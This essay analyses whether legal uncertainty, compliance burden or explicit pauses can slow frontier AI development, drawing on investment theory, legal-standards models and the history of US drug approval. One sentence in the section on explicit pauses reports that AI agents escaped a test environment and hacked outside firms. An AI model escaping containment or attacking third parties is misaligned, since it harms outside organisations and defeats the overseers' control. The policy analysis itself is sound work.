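# Legal uncertainty and explicit pauses as ways of slowing frontier AI development

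## What legal uncertainty, compliance burden and an explicit pause are

Legal uncertainty and explicit pauses are two ways law can slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence. An *explicit pause* is a declared halt or limit on specified work, with a stated scope and a stated condition or date for lifting it. *Legal uncertainty* is not knowing what a rule requires, whether it applies, whether anyone will enforce it, or what the consequences of breaking it will be. It can slow development even if nobody intends it to, because companies may hold back when they cannot tell what a court or regulator will do to them.

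The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Meanwhile, lawsuits and regulations affecting the same companies have accumulated without any plan for a slowdown. Some people expect them to slow AI about as well as a pause would. Others expect them to push the work abroad or to less careful developers.

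### Frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Developers make such a model in a training run, in which a large cluster of specialized chips processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on almost 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). Our World in Data puts that at more than 2,000 times the length of the English Wikipedia.

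Chips and staff are the largest costs of training a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that energy accounts for only 2 to 6 percent, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The final training run is also the smaller part of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

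Few organizations can pay for this. The United States had five to ten such firms, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal for regulating frontier AI. Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing for the year, about triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So a rule that changes the plans of half a dozen companies changes most frontier development, at least in the United States.

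### Four kinds of legal uncertainty

Legal scholars often reduce all uncertainty about the law to the probability of being punished. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* instead distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, which also apply to AI under slightly different names.

Uncertainty about *content* is doubt over what the law requires. Copyright is the leading example in AI. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, US courts had not settled whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, many of them stuck on preliminary questions.

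Uncertainty about *application* is doubt over whether a rule covers a particular firm or event. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that this may be partly because it is unclear what the duty covers.

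Uncertainty about *enforcement* is doubt over whether anyone will act on a violation. One proposed US framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up.

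Uncertainty about the *penalty* is uncertainty about how much a developer would have to pay if it lost a case. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* compared two state bills. One provided for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The other, in Rhode Island, would have let people injured by a model sue its developer under a standard close to strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. A developer serving both states could not have known the order of magnitude of the penalties to plan for.

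The four kinds affect firms differently. Suppose a company expects the law to require 50 units of care and supplies 60. If the true requirement lies between 40 and 60, the company is safe. If it lies between 20 and 80, with the same average, the company may be up to 20 units short. Regulators with limited budgets go after large shortfalls first, so the wider spread raises the risk of punishment, and the company gets no reward for exceeding the requirement, even by 40 units. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that unclear content and unclear facts hurt firms wherever regulators pick targets this way or penalties rise with the size of the violation.

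In their model, uncertainty about detection or the size of the sanction does no such harm if the average stays the same. That result assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. It applies less well to a young company that one judgment could bankrupt.

Vague law can even help a company that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. It improves the company's chances because the regulator may decide that the law requires very little, while a refusal is equally bad for the company however far its application fell short. This matters for AI because several proposals would require approval or testing before release.

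Nor does being worse off mean being more careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out the incentives for a firm that picks a level of risky activity *x*. The activity earns the firm *B(x)* and costs other people *L(x)*. The firm does not know where a court will draw the line; *F(x)* is the chance that the line falls below *x*, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is *B(x) − F(x)L(x)*. At the socially best level, where one more unit of activity earns the firm exactly what it costs everyone else, the payoff changes with *x* at the rate

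[1 − F(x)] L′(x) − F′(x) L(x).

The first term is positive because the firm may escape liability altogether, which tempts it to take more risk. The second term has the opposite effect, because more restraint lowers the firm's chance of having to pay full damages. Which effect is larger depends on how much harm is at stake and how sharply the firm's odds in court improve with restraint. A vague law can therefore produce excessive caution in one industry and recklessness in another, and we can't tell from the vagueness alone which to expect from AI developers.

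### Burden is a different thing

*Compliance burden* is the money, staff and time needed to meet a rule, however clear the rule is. People who complain of "regulatory uncertainty" often mean compliance burden.

A rule can impose a heavy compliance burden while leaving little legal uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, among other options, that each frontier company spend at least 70 percent of its computing on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Few companies would welcome this rule, but they could measure whether they complied. The hard part is telling safety research from capability research. The proposal avoids most of this difficulty by requiring companies to publish the safety work, so auditors can check that it was published without having to judge its purpose.

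A rule can be inexpensive to follow but unclear. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 US law, requires infrastructure operators to report certain attacks on their systems. Writing a report costs a large company little, but four years after Congress passed the law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the same problem with the phrase "critical safety incident" in proposals for AI.

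Many businesses say they would bear a greater burden to get rid of legal uncertainty. When an accounting firm surveyed 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning, though their answers did not commit them to paying more. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) cites this result as support for the model above. Burden alone can also hold back research. ICLE, a law-and-economics centre that favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules, cites a study in which the cost of regulation acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and cut innovation across the economy by 5.4 percent. The study measured the effect of regulatory burden, so it is not evidence about the effect of vague rules.

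Legal uncertainty and compliance burden often occur together. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews the reasons organizations give for dropping AI projects or never starting them. It lists the work of complying with AI regulation, missing guidance from regulators, fear of liability and doubts over intellectual property as separate reasons. A project stopped by all four is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

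### What makes a pause explicit

How definite a pause is depends on five terms: the work it covers, the capability or size at which it starts to apply, how long it lasts, how compliance is checked, and what ends it.

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (Rinehart, 2024, *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*). The threshold was vague because there is no agreed measure of a system's power. A statute with the same wording would have created legal uncertainty of its own.

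The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version as a stopgap. It covers any improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally. Compliance is simple to check because companies may use their computing only to serve customers and must leave the rest idle. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the government has put in place measures under which training can safely resume. Some progress would continue, because companies could generate training data in advance and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

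The definition excludes two similar cases. One is a *de facto moratorium*, a halt that no rule declares and that happens because authorities fail to decide or to approve. The other is a company pausing on its own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach in July 2026, in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms, forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's rivals did not have to pause theirs.

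### What "slowing AI" can mean

Much of the disagreement about legal friction comes from people measuring different things. Some point to a product withheld from a market and others to the next record-breaking training run, and both may be right.

*Development* is building a model, and *deployment* is letting people outside the company use it. If a chatbot reaches Europe months after America, its European deployment is late, but its development may not have been delayed at all. Law can affect the two very unevenly. Wilf-Townsend observes that developers have kept training on copyrighted material with no obvious harm from the unresolved suits, while health-care companies considering AI tools may find it rational to wait until the liability rules are clearer.

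*Frontier delay* is how much later anyone in the world first reaches a given level of capability. It can be far smaller than the delay to the company a rule affects. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, a two-year halt in the leading country alone would cause roughly one year of frontier delay for the next level of capability.

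A pause can delay early milestones much more than later ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a frontier laboratory, Gan (2026) measures delay by how many months late each capability milestone arrives. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is training anything, and quadrupling the computing spent on research doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the last milestone arrives after 18 months. If the laboratory stops all research for a year and then resumes with its usual share of computing, it has four times the chips it started with and moves twice as fast through each stage. Under Gan's equations, the last milestone then arrives at about 23 months, five months late, while the earliest milestones arrive almost a year late.

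With a lasting drag, by contrast, the delay grows over time. If legal work and caution permanently halved the computing that goes into capability research, the first milestones would hardly be late, but the last would come about four months late. In this scenario, a full year's stop delays the last milestone by nearly the same amount. The parameters are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so the exact number of months deserves little trust. The general lesson is more reliable. If chip purchases continue during a halt, part of the delay is made up later, while friction has to persist for its delay to build up.

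Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which accrues every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it lengthens exposure to existing models without making the steps safer. Only safety research reduces the total danger. In the scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A policy that first puts all computing into safety research, then catches up while using any spare computing to continue that research, lowers the chance to 8 percent, even if safety research has the lowest productivity at which the policy's promises can be kept. Under this policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. A lawsuit over training data might also delay a model by some months, but it would not move any computing to safety research.

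### The claim and its premises

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made an early case for taking a deliberate slowdown seriously in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace considered the objection that officials who do not understand AI could not regulate it. Andy Matuschak's notes summarize the reply as saying that obstruction takes no special insight, because regulation slows complicated things all the time. *Rein in the AI Revolution Through the Power of Legal Liability*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, argued for liability on practical grounds, calling it "much more doable than a six-month pause".

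The opponents hold different positions. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating now and to build the capacity to regulate well later. ICLE objects to the cost. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, wants stronger regulation and therefore opposes legal uncertainty, arguing that clear rules help companies invest while uncertain liability keeps them from acting. OpenAI says that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that nobody chose.

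Put carefully, the claim that legal uncertainty can do the work of a pause needs six premises:

1. Unclear rules deter investment in frontier AI, for instance because firms see a gain in postponing what they cannot undo until they know more.
2. The effect lasts, and does not vanish once courts rule or companies learn to live with the risk.
3. It reaches development and not only release.
4. The work does not move to another country.
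5. Less careful developers do not take it over.
6. An explicit pause would do no better.

The first three premises concern the companies that the law affects, and all three could be true while frontier development continued on schedule elsewhere. The fourth and fifth rule that out. A pause declared by a single country also depends on those two, so in the sixth, work that moves abroad or to careless rivals counts against friction only if a pause would have kept more of that work from moving.

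## When unclear rules make firms wait, and when a race makes them go ahead

The first premise is that unclear rules deter investment in frontier AI. The argument for it comes from an economic theory of investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives an early version, in which a firm cannot undo an investment and learns more about the likely returns as time passes. Such a firm may do well to put off a project that it expects to be profitable.

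### The value of waiting for a ruling

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 180 if a court allows it or 60 if the court does not. The court will rule in a year, and both rulings are equally likely. A firm that invests now can expect 120 back, a gain of 20. A firm that waits invests only after a favourable ruling, so it has an even chance of gaining 80 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected gain is 40 a year from now, worth about 36 today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so the firm does better to wait.

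Postponing the investment makes the firm about 16 better off. Economists call this gain the *option value of waiting*, because the firm is like the holder of a financial option, who can buy something at a set price but doesn't have to. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* became the standard account. Pindyck found that in many cases this value is large enough that a firm should go ahead only if the project is worth at least twice its direct cost.

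Bernanke's rule is to invest now only if delay costs more than the chance that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a year's delay costs about 2, because the expected profit of 20 arrives a year late. Avoiding a 50% chance of losing 40 is worth about 18 today. The difference is the 16 that the firm gains by waiting.

Bad news counts for much more than good news in this calculation. The firm would invest at once if the bad payoff rose from 60 to about 93, but the good payoff would have to triple, from 180 to 540, to have the same effect. In Bernanke's model, where a delay costs a fixed sum, the size of the good payoff makes no difference, provided the firm can still invest later.

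So the prospect of enormous profits does not by itself stop firms from waiting. Bernanke illustrated this with investors who must choose between energy-using and energy-saving machines without knowing whether a cartel of energy exporters will collapse. If they were putting all their money into machines and every payoff then rose, the smallest tenfold and the largest a thousandfold, investment would probably stop. The payoffs would be much further apart, so investors would gain more by finding out what happens to the cartel before they commit.

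A developer's incentive to wait therefore depends heavily on how much it would lose after a bad ruling. A developer that loses a copyright case can still use its chips to train on licensed text or to serve customers, but it can't recover the staff time and electricity that went into the forbidden model. If most of the spending keeps its value, the developer's bad payoff is closer to 93 than to 60, and it has little reason to wait. Bernanke's basic model leaves out investments that a firm can partly convert to another use, though he thought it could be extended to cover them.

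Waiting also pays off only if the ruling comes soon enough. If the ruling in the example were more than about seven years away, waiting would be worth less than 20 and the firm would do better to invest now. Bernanke argues more generally that uncertainty with no prospect of an early end does not delay investment. The first premise is therefore at odds with the second, that the effect lasts, because firms have the strongest reason to wait when they expect an answer soon.

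Lasting doubt can still deter firms by lowering the average return. If the chance of a favourable ruling fell to one in three, the project would earn nothing on average, and the firm would gain nothing by investing before the ruling, however far off it was. But the firm would then be responding to poor odds, and a clear prohibition would deter it at least as well.

### What a rival changes

The firm in the example had no competitors. Now suppose a rival enters during the year, which cuts the firm's good payoff from 180 to 120 if it waits. Waiting then gives the firm an even chance of gaining 20, which is worth about 9 today. Investing now is still worth 20, so the firm invests before the court decides.

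The firm stops waiting if the rival would take more than a fifth of the market's value, which would push the firm's late payoff below 144. If the rival's arrival would cut that payoff to 120, a 60 percent chance of arrival is enough to make waiting no better than investing now. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of the theory, similarly describes a rival's random arrival as the risk of a sudden drop in profitability, and notes that it favours earlier investment. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled firms that take each other's plans into account. In his model, competition eroded the value of waiting so much that firms invested almost as soon as they expected to cover their costs.

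This assumes that the firm that moves first keeps the full 180. If the rival reduces that payoff below about 158, the firm is better off waiting. In the extreme case, a favourable ruling lets anyone into the market, and newcomers keep arriving until the good payoff falls to the cost of 100. Investing before the ruling would then lose 20 on average, so no firm would do it. This case is relevant to copyright because a ruling would apply to many developers at once. Competition speeds up investment under unclear law only where an early lead is hard to take away.

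Sometimes the followers even do better than the leader. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, studied two firms in a market where the first entrant's efforts help the second. Each firm waits, hoping the other will go first, and both enter too late. Legal uncertainty can have the same effect, because the first company to be sued pays for the case that sets the precedent, while its competitors learn the rule for free. Regulators can also delay the leader. Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, cite a study of medical devices in which pioneers waited much longer for approval than the companies that followed them.

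Whether AI developers wait therefore depends on how much they think a lead is worth. A developer may believe that the first company to reach a new level of capability will win customers and staff, and use its own models to build the next ones faster. If so, it will expect little payoff from arriving late and will go ahead. A developer that expects to copy the leader cheaply has good reason to let the leader take the legal risk. The leader still goes ahead, so the follower's caution does little to slow frontier development.

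The example also shows how a binding pause differs from an unsettled lawsuit in a race. If a rule held back the rival for the same year, the late payoff would return to 180 and waiting would again be worth about 36. Under a lawsuit, each developer has to guess what its competitors will do, and they may be less cautious or face no suit.

### Too much care or too little

A firm decides how careful to be as well as whether to invest. Calfee and Craswell showed that a vague standard can push a firm towards either too much care or too little. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), they ran simulations to see which effect would be larger. In *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), Raskolnikov reran one of these simulations and added the chance that a court would uphold the firm's choice.

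In this simulation, the best level of some risky activity is 500 units. Firms expect courts to set the legal limit at 500 on average, with possible rulings spread around that figure in a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how wide the spread is.

| Standard deviation of expected rulings | Level of activity the firm chooses | Chance that a court upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | about 100% |
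| 50 | 425 | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

When the law is almost certain, the firm keeps its activity just under the legal limit. With moderate doubt, cutting back greatly improves its odds in court, so it cuts its activity well below the best level. With very wide doubt, cutting back hardly changes the odds and the firm has a good chance of paying nothing, so it does too much. The firm switches from too little activity to too much at a standard deviation of 400. Calfee and Craswell's formulas imply that, if harm rises in proportion to the activity, firms are too cautious as long as the standard deviation is below about 80 percent of the best level.

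This result is worrying for the most serious AI risks. If the right level of risk is very close to zero, even a small spread in the expected rulings is wide by comparison. Calfee and Craswell similarly conclude that, for accidents in general, vague law is most likely to make firms careless where proper care would nearly eliminate the risk. Vague law may work better against frequent, moderate harms, where the expected damages are substantial even for a careful firm.

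The outcome also depends on how much a firm owes for a slight violation. The simulation assumes that the firm pays for all the harm it causes, including harm that would have happened even if it had complied, so complying saves it from a large bill. If it pays only for the extra harm, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care but not too much. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) explains this with a cricket ground whose owner has to build a fence to protect passers-by. The best height is ten feet, but courts wrongly demand eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that the extra foot would have stopped, building ten feet and paying for those few is cheaper. If the owner is liable for every ball that comes over, however high, the extra foot may be worth building.

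Raising penalties is therefore a poor general remedy for unclear law. A common recommendation is to multiply damages to offset the chance that a violator escapes, so a firm with an even chance of losing in court would pay double. Calfee and Craswell show that this works only if firms pay for the extra harm alone. If firms pay for all the harm, the right level of damages depends on how vague the law is. In the simulation, bringing the firm back to the best level would require courts to cut damages to about 40 percent of the harm for a standard deviation of 100, and to raise them to about 1.4 times the harm for a standard deviation of 1,000.

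Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a developer trains on a particular collection of books. Schwartz reports that for such choices, both kinds of legal error make breaking the law more attractive. Firms gain less by obeying the law if courts sometimes punish the innocent, and risk less by breaking it if courts sometimes acquit the guilty. But where firms can adjust their care by degrees, Calfee and Craswell found that risk aversion made them more careful.

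Raskolnikov argues that the best level is often unknowable, and therefore looks at how likely a firm's choice is to survive in court. This measure gives simpler results. In the table and in most of the other scenarios, the chance falls steadily as the law becomes vaguer. Raskolnikov also expects compliance to weaken over time, because lawyers tend to converge on a common reading of a vague rule and clients press them to approve cheaper and more aggressive positions. Unless the authorities clarify the rule, or at least insist that its meaning is still unsettled, the accepted reading becomes steadily more lenient. Some legal scholars see the opposite drift in intellectual property, where cautious firms buy licences they may not need and courts come to treat licensing as normal. The pressure a vague rule puts on firms can therefore rise or fall while the rule stays the same.

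There is little evidence to test these models. Schwartz found no good data on how often courts misjudge the right level of care, or on how firms respond to those errors. Economists know much more about how uncertainty affects investment.

### What happened to investment when policy was uncertain

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from how often newspapers write about uncertain economic policy, and checked it against human readings of 12,000 articles. The US index rises sharply around close presidential elections, wars and budget disputes, such as the 2011 fight over the federal debt ceiling.

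The economists then compared firms that sell a lot to the government with firms that do not. When policy became more uncertain, the firms that sell a lot to the government had more volatile share prices and cut investment and employment. According to the Cato Institute's *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, a short version of the study, these effects remained strong after the economists controlled for the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect the stock market to swing. Firms in defence, health care and finance responded especially strongly to uncertainty about policy in their own fields.

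This comparison supports a causal effect on firms that depend on public spending. But as the three economists point out in LSE's *Higher policy uncertainty curbs business investment and employment growth*, it gives little indication of the size of the effect on the whole economy. To estimate that, they used statistical models of how national figures move together over time, for the United States and for a panel of 12 countries. Rises in the index tended to come before falls in investment, output and employment. This is weaker evidence of causation, because a looming recession can itself unsettle policy.

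Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used a news-based index to study investment by individual companies. They estimated that doubling policy uncertainty lowers a firm's quarterly investment rate by about 8.7 percent on average (Purdue University, 2017). The index nearly tripled during the 2008 financial crisis. By their estimate, policy uncertainty may account for almost a third of the 32 percent fall in capital investment over the period they studied.

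Gulen and Ion found that the link between uncertainty and lower investment was significantly stronger for firms whose investments are harder to reverse. This supports the theory, because the option value of waiting would produce that pattern, while a general loss of confidence would not obviously do so. But an 8.7 percent cut in investment is far from a halt, and it follows a doubling of uncertainty across the whole economy.

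Tariffs offer a cleaner test, because a threat can disappear while the tariff itself stays almost the same. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão studied China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before then, Congress could have withdrawn China's normal tariff rates in any year, and Chinese firms had to consider that threat before paying the unrecoverable start-up costs of exporting to America. Handley and Limão estimate that the end of the threat can account for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. This suggests that a recurring threat can hold back investment for many years. The threatened loss was also severe, because much higher tariffs would have applied to every later sale.

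The studies differ on how long the effect lasts. In a 2009 article, Nicholas Bloom, one of the creators of the newspaper index, simulated a sudden burst of uncertainty using a model fitted to company data. In the simulation, firms stopped hiring and investing, and output fell sharply, recovered quickly and then rose above its earlier path for a while. The pattern is slower in Gulen and Ion's data, where the effect on investment grows for four or five quarters and can still be present after eight, and the rebound takes two to three years.

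Bernanke's model of the energy cartel shows how such a rebound happens. At first investors doubt that the cartel will last, and they keep buying energy-using machines. As it survives, the future becomes harder to predict, so they stop buying and save their money. Once they believe the cartel will last, they spend their savings on energy-saving machines in one burst. A developer can likewise hold back money during a lawsuit and spend it on chips after the ruling, perhaps better ones. This would make up part of the lost time, as in the pause that Gan modelled.

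National data may be a poor guide to legal uncertainty in a single industry, because a fight over the federal budget differs from doubt about what a statute means. Kwon and colleagues review studies that offer a closer comparison, and the results are mixed. One linked uncertainty about the strictness of US antitrust enforcement to lower business investment. Another, of 300 organizations under Australia's clean energy law, found that the law's flexible rules led them to favour short-term investments over long-term ones. German power companies, by contrast, did not necessarily put off investing when Europe's carbon trading scheme left them unsure of the rules, because they had strategic reasons to go ahead. A survey of firms in 135 countries found that those facing more economic or political uncertainty were more likely to introduce new production processes.

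### AI investment in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI roughly tripled its computing budget from 2025 to 2026 while the copyright suits over training data remained undecided. Unclear law did not stop investment in frontier AI in those years.

The theory can account for this because the developers, unlike the lone firm in the example, have close rivals and expect a lead to be valuable. They also spend much of their money on chips that will be useful whatever a court decides. Waiting is even less attractive because the copyright suits have dragged on with no clear date for an answer. Few of these conditions apply to the health-care companies that Wilf-Townsend thought might sensibly wait, since they can usually buy the same tool, or a better one, a year later. If the theory is right, unclear law should delay the use of AI by such companies much more than it delays the building of frontier models.

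Total spending does not show how much the law mattered, because nobody can observe what developers would have spent under settled rules. A study modelled on Gulen and Ion's would compare developers that had more to lose from a bad ruling with those that had less, or compare spending that a court could make worthless with spending that it could not. It might find that legal doubt changed what the companies bought, for instance by pushing them towards licensed data, without reducing the total.

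AI companies do seem to find legal uncertainty costly. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the theory to governments, which can also wait until they know more about a technology. Rinehart opposes hurried AI laws but accepts that a regulator's freedom to wait creates costly uncertainty for companies. That would explain why large technology companies often ask for federal rules. Meta, for example, supports a federal law on children's apps. Rinehart thinks its main aim is probably to reduce its own legal risk, since one federal law would be easier to follow than many state laws and court cases. A company may spend a good deal to escape legal uncertainty and still keep building while the uncertainty lasts.

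## Drug lag: how much delay approval rules caused and how long it lasted

Medicines are the best-documented case of law slowing a technology. Economists and pharmacologists have measured the delay as *drug lag*, which is how much later a medicine reaches one country than another. Their work bears mainly on two of the premises, that a delay lasts and that it affects development as well as release. It is weaker evidence on whether unclear rules deter investment, because the rule that delayed medicines was fairly clear.

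### How a medicine gets approved

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it on animals, then sends the results and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. The trials usually have three phases. The first tests for harm in a small group of people, the second tests for the right dose and signs that the drug works, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then submits all its evidence to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the drug may go on sale.

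Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a toxic solvent killed 105 people (*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*). Under this earlier, looser system, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period.

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959 on high drug prices and exaggerated claims. His bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for trials. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to give "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, according to the agency's historian in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris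 Drug Amendments of 1962*. The amendments also gave the FDA power over human trials and removed the time limit on its decisions. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within that limit, but now it had to wait for the agency's approval.

Companies knew they needed approval, but they were less certain what counted as enough evidence. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, and Louis Lasagna complained in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that FDA officials had wide latitude and could try to win an argument by hinting at trouble for a company's other applications. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published the book.

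### Counting the missing drugs

Wardell compared the United States with Britain. Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, but *Orphans in the Market* describes the 1963 British system as voluntary, with more emphasis on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. British companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971.

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) covers the decade from 1962 to 1971. The fuller account in Wardell and Lasagna lists 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine. By the end of 1971, 82 of them had reached both countries. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years. The United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years, and 14 reached both countries in the same year. Across all 82, Britain's average lead was about nine months.

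The larger difference was in the other 98 drugs, of which 77 were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Because the count stopped at a fixed date, the 77 include some drugs that reached the United States later. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached American patients in 1973, more than five years after British ones, and the United States was the 56th country to get it.

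The gap was widest for heart, lung and stomach drugs and for diuretics. In cancer drugs the two countries were about level.

The harm to patients is harder to establish. Britain had a safer kind of sleeping pill five years before the FDA approved one in 1971. Econlib, an online economics library, credits Wardell with estimating that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because of this delay. But in Wardell and Lasagna's book, 3,700 is a low estimate of all accidental US deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills over those five years. They judged that about a third of these deaths, some 1,200, were preventable, because the safer pills had taken a third of the market in New Zealand, where health officials recommended them.

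### How much of the fall the law explains

American patients were also getting fewer new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Sam Peltzman, an economist, wanted to know how many there would have been without the law. He assumed that companies want a stock of drugs suited to the size of the market they expect, and that each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the drugs they have already launched. This gives the equation

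*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*,

where *n* is the number of new drugs in a year and *N* the number already launched. *X* and *P* are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors about two years earlier, when companies had to plan. With data for 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated *k* at 0.67, so companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was lower by 25 a year on average, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

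One objection is that introductions were already falling before the amendments could have had any effect, from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962. Peltzman's equation accounts for almost all of this earlier fall, but it also predicts a recovery that never came, and the size of his estimate depends on that prediction. The prediction rests on 15 yearly observations and assumes that new drugs were as easy to find in the 1960s as in the 1950s.

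Another objection is that many of the lost drugs were useless and that the law was meant to remove them. Peltzman checked this against a handbook that the American Medical Association published in 1971, counting a drug as doubtful if the handbook suggested that it might not work or was no better than a cheaper one. By this broad definition, 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 that the handbook assessed were doubtful, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. If those shares held for the longer periods, nearly three quarters of the missing drugs would have been worth having, and the number of worthwhile new drugs fell from about 33 a year to about 15, a drop of 56 percent, compared with 61 percent for all new drugs.

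Similar evidence comes from California's list of effective, inexpensive medicines that the state would pay for on behalf of poor patients. The list included 43 percent of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 but only 29 percent of those from 1964 to 1970, although the later ones had passed the stricter test. Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA's review. His case is weaker for mixtures of existing drugs, which made up most of the other new products, because the handbook criticized many of them. The number of new mixtures also fell by about two thirds.

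The hardest objection to answer is that drug discovery slowed in other countries too. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, pointed out that England, France and Germany were also approving fewer new drugs, and took this as a sign that the industry was maturing. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide alone had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's method cannot test either explanation because it attributes the whole shortfall to the law.

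### Britain as the comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of scientific difficulty and fear of another thalidomide by using Britain as a control. Scientific difficulty and fear should have affected both countries, but only the United States began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. The economists counted the new drugs that laboratories in each country discovered and brought to market there, and divided that count by research spending about five years earlier.

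| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, US | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States. It also fell about threefold in Britain, where the amendments did not apply, so much of the US fall would probably have happened without them.

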